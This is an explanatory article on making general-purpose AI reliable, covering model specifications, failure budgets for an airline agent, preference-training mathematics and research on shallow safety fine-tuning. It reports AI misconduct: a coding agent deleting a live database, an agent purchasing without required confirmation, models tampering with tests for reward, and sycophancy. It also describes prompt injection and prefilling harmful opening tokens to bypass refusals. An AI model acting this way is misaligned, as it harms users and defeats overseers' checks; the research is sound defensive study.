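# Designing general-purpose AI to behave reliably across deployment contexts

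## What reliability means and why general-purpose models make it hard

General-purpose AI can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators, coding assistants, and agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions over several steps with little supervision. A developer trains such a model once, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Other people then deploy it for tasks and in languages that nobody listed beforehand. Its deployment context consists of its users, tasks and languages, the instructions and tools it gets, and how long it works.

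Reliability is the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends, over repeated use and in the conditions it actually encounters. Most of that wording comes from a series of international reports that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired since 2024, with an advisory panel nominated by some thirty governments. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote of an ability to "consistently perform its intended function". In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define reliability by intended function alone. "Consistently" is worth keeping, because nobody can depend on a system that handles a request well one day and fails at the same request the next.

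### Capability, safety and security

Capability is whether a system can do a task at all. A system that gets a task right nine times in ten is capable of it, but if it does the task ten thousand times a day, it gets a thousand wrong.

People often confuse capability with reliability. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. Bengio recounts that some lawyers took this as a reason to use it in their practice, and those who did not check its work adequately faced professional consequences for its errors. Leading models now pass medical exams too, yet in a study that Bengio and colleagues cite in the 2026 edition, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That figure could partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge, which would be a capability problem. The same review describes a clearer case, in which researchers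 fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The benchmarks did not capture this change, and researchers who study agents have begun to score reliability separately, on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

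Safety in the broad sense covers much more than reliability. A model that dependably helps a fraudster write scam letters is unsafe, even though it works exactly as that user intends. Unreliability can also do little harm, as when a model mixes up film trivia. Safety research also covers effects such as job losses, which can result from systems that work well.

Security concerns deliberate attempts to make a system fail. In a prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them follows them against its user's wishes. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues distinguish such attacks from unintended failures, but the same weakness can lead to both. For example, safeguards sometimes stop working when a request is in a language that is rare in the model's training data. An attacker can exploit this on purpose, but it is a reliability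 failure only when an ordinary speaker of that language runs into it by accident.

### How developers build a general-purpose system

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers train the model instead of writing rules for it to follow. A training algorithm runs examples through the network, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the network, which may have billions or even trillions of weights, performs the task well.

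Development starts with pretraining, in which developers collect and filter an enormous body of text, often with images and audio, and train the model to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

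Developers shape a pretrained model's behaviour through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training process rewards some of them. The reward can be based on human raters' preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers also use post-training to teach many models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps on hard problems. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful or unwanted behaviour. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, warned that the amount of human feedback in fine-tuning is tiny compared with the trillions of data points in pretraining, and so may not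 fully remove what the model picked up from them.

A model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful content. To build an agent, developers add a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. After release, they keep changing the system by fine-tuning the model further or connecting it to databases of recent facts.

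Unreliability can enter at any of these points. Predicting the next word is only loosely related to giving accurate help. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and several widely used chatbots have learned to endorse users' opinions regardless of the truth. Even with correct feedback, a model may learn a solution that works on the training examples but fails in new situations. The scaffold also matters, because the same model may do well with one set of tools and instructions and badly with another. A claim that a model is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system the model is used in.

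### What an engineered component has and a model lacks

The specification for a boiler's pressure relief valve gives the pressure at which it must open. The maker states the temperatures and fluids the valve can handle, and the installer uses it only within those limits. An inspector who has doubts can take the valve apart and look at the spring.

A general-purpose model has nothing comparable on any of these counts. Several developers publish a specification, or "constitution", describing how their models should behave. But the Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, lists drawing precise lines between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour as an ongoing problem (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Unlike a valve specification, a model's specification has to deal with cases such as biology lab protocols, some of which serve both harmless and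 harmful experiments.

The operating conditions of a general-purpose model have no fixed limits. Users can type anything, in any of thousands of languages, and many models now also accept images and sound. Developers therefore cannot list every case in advance, let alone test them all.

In 2024 Bengio wrote that general-purpose models "do not come with blueprints", and compared scientists' understanding of them to their understanding of brains or cells rather than of aeroplanes or power plants. Size and complexity alone don't explain this, since a web search engine is also enormous, yet its developers can say what a given file of code does and investigate why a particular result came up. Developers can read all the weights in a neural network, but any one behaviour is spread over a great many of them. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal components do, has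 made progress, but its methods still need major simplifying assumptions.

A model's opacity may matter less by itself than it seems to. A spam filter may also be a learned model that nobody fully understands, yet people rely on spam filters. A filter's job is so narrow that engineers can measure its main errors, such as legitimate messages sent to the junk folder, with fairly high confidence. Testing can substitute for understanding when the conditions of use are bounded and everyone agrees on what counts as an error, but it can't do so for general-purpose models.

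The difference becomes concrete when someone asks for a number. Certification practice for airliners requires that a failure condition with catastrophic results occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In nuclear power, some regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Nobody flies a billion test hours to confirm the aviation figure. Engineers work it out from the parts. Suppose a flight-control function runs on two independent computers, each of which fails in about one hour out of 100,000. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

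1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000,

or one in ten billion, which beats the target. The multiplication holds only if the failures really are independent. If a tenth of one computer's failures also take out the other, the joint figure climbs to about one in a million, a thousand times too high.

This method doesn't work for a general-purpose model, which has no components with known failure rates to combine. Adding a second copy of the model as a check doesn't make the calculation possible, because agents built on the same base model may fail on the same inputs, and even models from different developers can process information in similar ways. In 2024 and again in January 2025, Bengio wrote that computer scientists could give no guarantee of the form "System X will not do Y". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that there is also no robust, quantifiable assurance that a system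 will consistently complete its tasks correctly.

The comparison with aviation seems unfair. The aviation target covers only catastrophes, whereas error rates for AI usually count every mistake, and no doctor or lawyer works to a standard of one error in a billion. The standard for most uses of AI should therefore be far less strict than the aviation one. But Bengio and colleagues give reasons why human error rates aren't a safe standard: AI failures can occur on a much larger scale, their timing is hard to predict, and users tend to trust answers that sound confident.

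### How these systems fail

The 2026 edition sorts the documented failures into five groups. The examples below are ones that Bengio and colleagues list there.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The system presents false or invented information as fact | Citing a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist |
| Basic reasoning failure | The system gets a simple inference or calculation wrong | Failing to infer a basic causal relationship |
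| Out-of-distribution failure | The system fails on unfamiliar or unusual inputs | Misclassifying an image when the background lighting changes |
| Tool-use failure | An agent misuses a tool or loses track of its own work | Sending a user's private image to a third-party tool |
| Multi-agent failure | Several agents miscoordinate or work against each other | Mismanaging a shared resource because individual incentives conflicted with the common good |

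These groups describe symptoms, and a single cause can produce several of them. For example, outdated information appears under hallucination here, while the January 2025 edition put it under failures of contextual knowledge. That earlier table had only three groups, all about a system's statements or inferences. The entries for tools and for multiple agents are new and reflect how quickly developers have moved from chatbots to agents.

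Errors can do more harm when a model acts as an agent. A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, but an agent may already have acted, as when a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a customer's live database in 2025. Errors can also spread between agents. If a lead agent splits a literature review among helpers and one of them returns a false finding, the others may build on it. Evidence on multi-agent failures is limited so far, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They found few empirical reports of such failures from systems in actual use.

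### Two years of international assessments

The May 2024 interim report, the work of 75 experts, listed the difficulty of making these systems "reliably behave as intended" among the technical factors that contribute to many different risks. By January 2025 this had been framed as a research question, "How can general-purpose AI be designed to behave reliably?", and Bengio reported broad consensus among researchers that progress on it would help. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a statement from the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, listed it among the areas that urgently need research. That October, Bengio (2025) noted in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update between full editions, that new training techniques had let systems work on their own for longer, which made them harder to oversee.

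In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, and that companies have deployed far more of them as a result. Hallucinations have become less likely. Coding agents could by then reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, though this figure will date quickly. Systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex work, and they failed more often on longer tasks. Developers can reduce failures by having a model look facts up in a database before it answers, training it on deliberately difficult inputs, or trying an agent out in a closed environment first. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of these methods ensures the high reliability that critical domains require.

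Both halves of that finding are expert judgements based on a survey of the literature, not measurements. The review gives no figure for the reliability a critical domain requires, and it reports that systematic evaluations of agent reliability are few and follow no common standard. It finds that nobody has yet demonstrated high reliability, but it doesn't show that high reliability is impossible.

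Evidence from later in 2026 supports much the same conclusions. In the Singapore Consensus of July, Bengio and colleagues again find that hallucinations have decreased in the leading models. They also write that agents can still be unreliable and take harmful actions, that benchmarks consistently overstate what agents can dependably do in real tasks, and that doubts about reliability and security are now a leading obstacle to adoption. This isn't fully independent confirmation, because Bengio had a leading role in both documents, they share several other contributors, and the Singapore group drew partly on the international reports. Still, the group kept the warning after five more months of evidence from a period of fast progress.

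The February finding leaves out their judgement that some recent AI incidents were probably preventable with established methods, including fine-tuning, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. If they are right, the shortfall is partly due to developers who had suitable methods but did not use them well enough, and better methods alone won't close it.

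## Stating the intended behaviour and the tolerable failure rate

Before anyone can train a system to be reliable, or test whether it is, somebody has to write down what it should do, for whom, and how often it may fail in each way. Suppose an airline wants an AI customer service agent that changes bookings, issues refunds, and gets 10,000 requests a day. "Help the customer" is a poor specification because some customers will demand refunds they aren't owed, and others will ask for a former partner's flight details. The airline has to decide what the agent owes to the customer, to the airline, and to passengers who aren't in the conversation.

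### Specification and validation

A specification defines the behaviour people want from a system. Validation checks whether that behaviour is what users, the developer or society need. If the airline specifies that the agent must end every conversation within three minutes, the agent may do so every time and still leave stranded passengers without a flight.

This kind of mistake produced chatbots that learned to agree with their users, most visibly a 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew. Approval was easy to measure, but it wasn't what people needed. Testing against the specification can't reveal such an error, because the system meets the specification. The airline would have to check what happens to customers afterwards, such as whether they reached their destination or had to call again.

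### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

The airline usually has a starting point, because the developer of the model it buys has trained that model towards a published description of good behaviour. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that these values often conflict. The Spec therefore also needs a procedure for choosing between instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command.

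OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order of authority as root, system, developer, user, guideline. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them. Businesses and users can't override system-level rules either. The developer is whoever builds a product on the model, so here the airline is the developer and its customer is the user. If the airline tells the agent never to book hotels and a customer asks for one, the agent should follow the airline's instruction.

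The two lowest levels also hold defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for anything else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change, and tone as a guideline, which the model may adapt to the conversation without being told to.

Mowshowitz finds the chain of command essentially unchanged in the October version, with one exception that matters for agents. The principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions has moved from root to user level, so a user can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice, given what users could already do.

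Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also distinguishes the company, the businesses that deploy Claude (called operators) and users, but ranks them less strictly. Claude should treat an operator's instructions much as an employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer, and follow them even if the operator gives no reason, provided a legitimate one is plausible. Operators cannot remove some protections for users. For example, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

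Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Each approach involves a trade-off for reliability. Explicit rules reduce variation across similar requests, as OpenAI argues, and they let outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended. But rules don't cover every case, and where they don't, the result depends on the model's judgement. OpenAI accepts this, and expects reliability to depend increasingly on broader skills such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding bad surprises.

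Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, for how well models follow the Spec. An airline would still need its own tests, because the Spec covers the model and not the product built around it.

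### Where the principles collide

Ranking instructions by source doesn't settle conflicts between principles of similar standing. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They paired values from a set of more than 3,000 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write over 300,000 requests in which serving one value meant sacrificing the other. They gave these requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

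The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec in force at the time. In the cases where the twelve models had disagreed most, all five broke the Spec 5 to 13 times as often as in other cases. Part of the problem was the Spec's own wording. For instance, its principle of assuming good intentions can conflict with a safety restriction when a request has both harmless and harmful uses. Three AI models acting as judges agreed only moderately on whether an answer complied.

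These numbers are a poor guide to how often ordinary users run into a conflict, because the researchers built the requests to be hard. Models from different companies may also disagree because the companies made different choices on purpose. The judges' disagreement seems more serious, because nobody can measure a failure rate for a rule if careful readers can't agree on whether an answer breaks it. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October version have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

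### Requests that leave things out

Even perfectly consistent rules have to be applied to incomplete requests. A user who asks an agent to "delete files to free disk space" hasn't said which files to delete, how much space to free, or whether copies exist elsewhere. An agent that deletes the largest files first follows the request literally but may destroy years of work.

People reasonably leave these details out because they assume anyone would know not to touch the photos, and because writing a complete instruction could take longer than doing the job. The model has only the current interaction to work from, which rarely includes the user's full situation.

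OpenAI's guidance on side effects favours reversible steps and actions in proportion to the goal. This helps only partly when an agent is asked to free disk space, because moving files to the recycle bin is reversible but frees no space until somebody empties the bin. Asking about every file would be safe but would make the agent useless. A sensible agent might clear temporary files at once, then show the user a list of large old files and wait for a decision. The specification has to separate the gaps the agent may fill by itself from those it must ask about, and the natural way to divide them is by how hard a wrong guess would be to undo.

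### Can a general-purpose system have approved operating conditions?

Makers of self-driving cars avoid much of this by limiting the conditions in which the car drives itself. These conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day, are called the operational design domain. In 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for use on motorways at up to 60 km/h. When the conditions no longer hold, the car prompts the driver to take over.

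This works because the car can measure most of the conditions and someone can take over. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, but a product built on it can have a partial one. The airline can restrict its agent to bookings made directly with the airline, refunds below a fixed sum, and languages in which the agent has been tested. Ordinary software can check the first two exactly.

What customers write is much harder to bound. Speed is a number, but "a routine booking question" isn't, and the software that decides whether a message counts as one is usually another language model with its own errors. Suppose 5% of messages fall outside the agent's remit and the filter wrongly admits 1% of those. Then

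10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

messages a day reach the agent in conditions for which nobody approved it. The airline can therefore set firm limits on what its agent does and only approximate limits on what it has to respond to.

### Rules and failure targets for the airline agent

Within those limits, the airline might write six rules:

1. Discuss or change a booking only with a customer whose identity the booking system has verified.
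2. Change or cancel a flight only after the customer has agreed to the new itinerary and its price.
3. Pay a refund only when the fare rules or passenger-rights law require one, and pass anything above €500 to staff.
4. State a policy only as it stands in the airline's current documents, and say so when they don't cover the case.
5. Pass medical problems, children travelling alone and any request for a human to staff.
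6. Tell a customer that something is done only after the booking system confirms it.

Six rules make fifteen pairs, so the airline can run a small version of the stress test by hand, writing a hard case for each pair. For example, a customer might ask to change a sick relative's flight but be unable to pass the identity check. Rule 1 forbids the change and rule 5 sends the case to staff, so the airline should specify what the agent may tell the customer in the meantime.

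Next come the failures, ranked by severity. The costs and rates here are illustrative.

| Failure | Cost of each | Tolerable rate | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a simple request to staff needlessly | €2 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| Misstating a policy | €20 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| Refunding the wrong amount | €200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| Cancelling a flight the customer wanted to keep | €2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |
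| Showing a passenger's details to somebody else | Not priced | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every hundred days |

The airline budgets €200 a day, or €73,000 a year, for the failures in each of the first four rows, so a failure that costs ten times as much must happen a tenth as often. This calculation doesn't work for privacy failures, because they harm a passenger and the law forbids them whatever the cost, so the airline sets that rate as low as it thinks achievable.

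The five rows together allow about 111 failures a day, a success rate of 98.9%. An agent that wrongly cancelled 111 flights a day would have the same success rate, at a cost of €222,000 a day, so a single accuracy target would not distinguish it from an agent that stayed within the limit in each row.

Weighting failures by severity helps only partly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate a safety score for agents as

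safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

where a violation means breaking a set constraint, and severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with low-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9975. An agent with high-severity violations in 0.25% of tasks gets exactly the same score. The weights also differ only by a factor of four, while the airline's costs differ by a factor of a thousand. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging can hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. A separate limit for each kind of failure carries that reasoning further.

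A rate also needs a stated denominator. If 1,000 of the day's 10,000 requests involve refunds, one wrong refund a day is 1 in 10,000 requests but 1 in 1,000 refund requests. An average can also hide a group of customers whom the agent serves badly. If 100 requests a day are in Portuguese and the daily wrong refund is always among them, the rate for Portuguese requests is 1 in 100. The airline should set limits for each language and type of request as well as overall.

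### Reviewed and unattended use

These limits apply to failures that take effect. If a member of staff checks each refund before the airline pays it, the model itself can be wrong more often. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of wrong refunds. The model can then get 1 request in 500 wrong and still meet the target:

1/500 × 1/20 = 1/10,000.

Without review, the model has to achieve a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by itself, so a model that is reliable enough to draft refunds may not be reliable enough to issue them.

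That calculation depends heavily on the 95% catch rate. Reviewers who see hundreds of correct refunds in a row may stop looking closely, so the catch rate could fall as the model improves. Reviewing 10,000 requests at one minute each would also take about 167 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 people. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of checking, was the most common concern about AI.

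The timing of review also matters, because an airline can recover a wrong refund after an audit the next morning but can't put a passenger back on a flight that has already left. The airline might therefore have people approve cancellations but let the agent issue small refunds without approval. It can rely on a review step only if the agent can't skip it. Rabanser and colleagues recount that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to obtain.

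### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets some of these duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.

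Article 15 gives no failure rate. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so providers have to do a calculation like the one above and defend it. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An agent that only changes bookings and issues refunds is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the airline would have to set its limits without Article 15.

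## Training the behaviour in, and where safety fine-tuning stops short

The airline now has six rules and a limit on each kind of failure, but a language model has no component where developers can install a rule. They have to train the behaviour through examples and scores, and what the model does in cases that no example covered depends on how it generalises.

### From written examples to scored answers

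*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. These steps are still the standard method.

The first training method is supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, the training set had about 13,000 prompts with answers that people had written. At each position in an answer, the algorithm raised the probability of the token (a word or part of a word) that the writer had used.

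Writing good answers is slow, and people usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better. In the second step, contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score preferred answers higher. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

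Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question. The preferences it learned were mostly those of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. However, contractors who had contributed no training data liked the results about as much as those who had.

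Developers now often have another AI model do some of the comparing, guided by written principles. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that this can save annotation work but doesn't remove the human choices, since people still write the principles.

### One preference pair from the airline agent

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of the reinforcement learning step as making this quantity as large as possible:

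E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E means the average over requests and the model's answers. The model being trained is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The starting model, after supervised fine-tuning, is π₀. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over π's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

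The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from. The penalty also stops the language model from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) mostly used a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, with a lower value for larger reward models, which seem harder to exploit.

Suppose a customer whose father has died asks the airline agent about a reduced fare, and the airline's documents mention none. In answer A, the agent tells the customer this and offers to pass them to staff. In answer B, the agent promises to refund half the fare. Rule 4 requires A because it allows the agent to state a policy only as it stands in the documents. For simplicity, assume that these are the only possible answers, that the starting model gives A 20% of the time, and that 55 of 100 raters prefer A. The other 45 choose B because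 it sounds kinder and nothing on their screen shows that it is false.

The reward model treats the odds that a rater prefers A to B as e^(r(A) − r(B)). Odds of 55 to 45 therefore mean a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The objective has an exact best solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.05, the exponent 1/β is 20, so

odds of A after training = (20/80) × (55/45)²⁰ ≈ 13.8,

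and the agent gives the honest answer about 93% of the time. The result depends heavily on the raters:

| Raters who prefer the honest answer | Its odds are multiplied by | Answers that invent the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1/55 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 80% |
| 55% | 55 | 6.7% |
| 60% | 3,325 | 0.1% |

Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and a real model chooses among countless answers, so the swings in practice should be less extreme. But the formula multiplies B's starting probability by a positive number, so training makes B less likely but never rules it out. In the 55% case, perfect honesty even lowers the score. If B scores zero, a model that always gives A gets 0.120 after the penalty, while the model that invents a discount 6.7% of the time gets 0.124.

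Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same theoretical optimum without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best solution so that the two models' probabilities stand in for the reward. For each pair, training then reduces

loss = −log σ(β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero, σ is one half and the loss is 0.69. Training makes A more likely and B less likely, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Once A has risen from 20% to 60%, the expression inside σ is 0.05 × (ln 3 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.09, and the loss has fallen only to 0.65. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run, but it learns from the same votes. If most raters like the invented discount, DPO teaches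 the model to invent it.

### When the reward is wrong

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how a reward can go wrong even when its signals look reasonable. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are often informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI conceded, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update's changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

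A reward meant for one context can change a model's behaviour in others. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. The cause was a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality that happened to favour creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That works out at about 78 times as many per answer as in the other modes. The other third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, because a feedback loop in training had spread the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often even though it never had the personality, because its training had started before anyone found the cause.

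Automatic checks can go wrong too. A model rewarded for passing software tests can earn that reward by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the program. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited such loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. They treat this as suggestive because it concerns only one model family. They also caution that stronger optimisation does not always widen the gap between the reward and the real goal, since performance on both sometimes improves together.

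### How far into an answer safety fine-tuning reaches

Even a correct reward may change less than it seems to. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer safety fine-tuning takes effect. They compared the base and fine-tuned versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every position in the answer, they gave both versions the request and the text so far, then computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions. A high value means fine-tuning changed what the model would write at that point.

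The fine-tuned model's predictions diverged strongly from the base model's for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were close to them further into the answer.

Two other tests suggest that whether a model answers harmfully depends heavily on the opening words of its reply. The fine-tuned Llama model began its reply to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, without any safety training. The fine-tuned model normally gave almost no harmful answers, but when Qi and colleagues started its reply with the first five tokens of one, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with forty tokens.

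Ordinary users don't write the start of the model's reply, but it can still start badly by chance because models choose their words partly at random. When the researchers sampled answers with different randomness settings, 54.9% of the harmful requests led to a harmful answer.

### Why the later tokens change so little

Qi and colleagues attribute models' failure to stop partway through a harmful answer to the training data. Nobody writes example answers that start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this either, because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that would be penalised.

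Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal weakens over the course of an answer. In their account, early tokens get strong corrections because they influence everything after them, while later tokens get weak corrections and stay incompletely trained. As a sign of incomplete training, the researchers count the tokens to which the base model still assigns a higher probability than the fine-tuned model does. This sign seems weak, because probabilities add up to one, so any position where the two models differ must have such tokens. The count was in fact higher at the start of answers, where training had changed the model most. The researchers also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a fine-tuned Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

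*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue whatever it has begun. After "I cannot fulfill", even a base model confidently predicts the rest of a refusal, so training has little to correct there. The researchers prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal at that position is at most a constant times √(2ε). At a probability of 98%, √(2ε) is 0.2, so the signal is weak. But they concede that real probabilities are often nearer 50%, where √(2ε) is 1 and the bound doesn't show that the signal is weak. The measured probabilities do rise sharply after the first few tokens, so the mechanism is plausible, though the theorem covers only an idealised version of it.

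If position alone weakened the training signal, later tokens should be hard to train on any data, but if the model's confidence is the cause, they should train readily when the data contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Qi and colleagues' attempt at deeper training fits the second prediction better.

### Training on recovery from a bad start

The researchers built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the training cases, the model learned to refuse immediately. In the rest, its response already contained the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and it learned to break off and refuse. They also mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

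After this training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions.

| Test on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general helpfulness hardly suffered. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

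Recovery training doesn't fully carry over to parts of an answer it didn't cover. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful text at the start of an answer, then tested it with harmful text at random points inside a refusal. With 25 harmful tokens, the model failed in 3.8% of cases at the start and 18.4% elsewhere. When they trained instead on whichever positions the model handled worst, the failure rate elsewhere fell to 2.7%, while the rate at the start rose to 6.5%.

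Other methods deepen the effect without such artificial examples. Bach and colleagues penalised the tokens that their marker picked out and tested four open models with harmful text already in place. Harmful answers fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Penalising those tokens helped despite the marker's weakness as an explanation, though the benefit varied a lot between models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100.

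### What these measurements leave open

Ulurmak and Kurban accept that safety behaviour was concentrated in the early output tokens of the models Qi and colleagues tested, but not that this establishes a single shallow structure in all fine-tuned models or explains every way of bypassing a refusal. They also caution that studies tracing refusals to a few internal components don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

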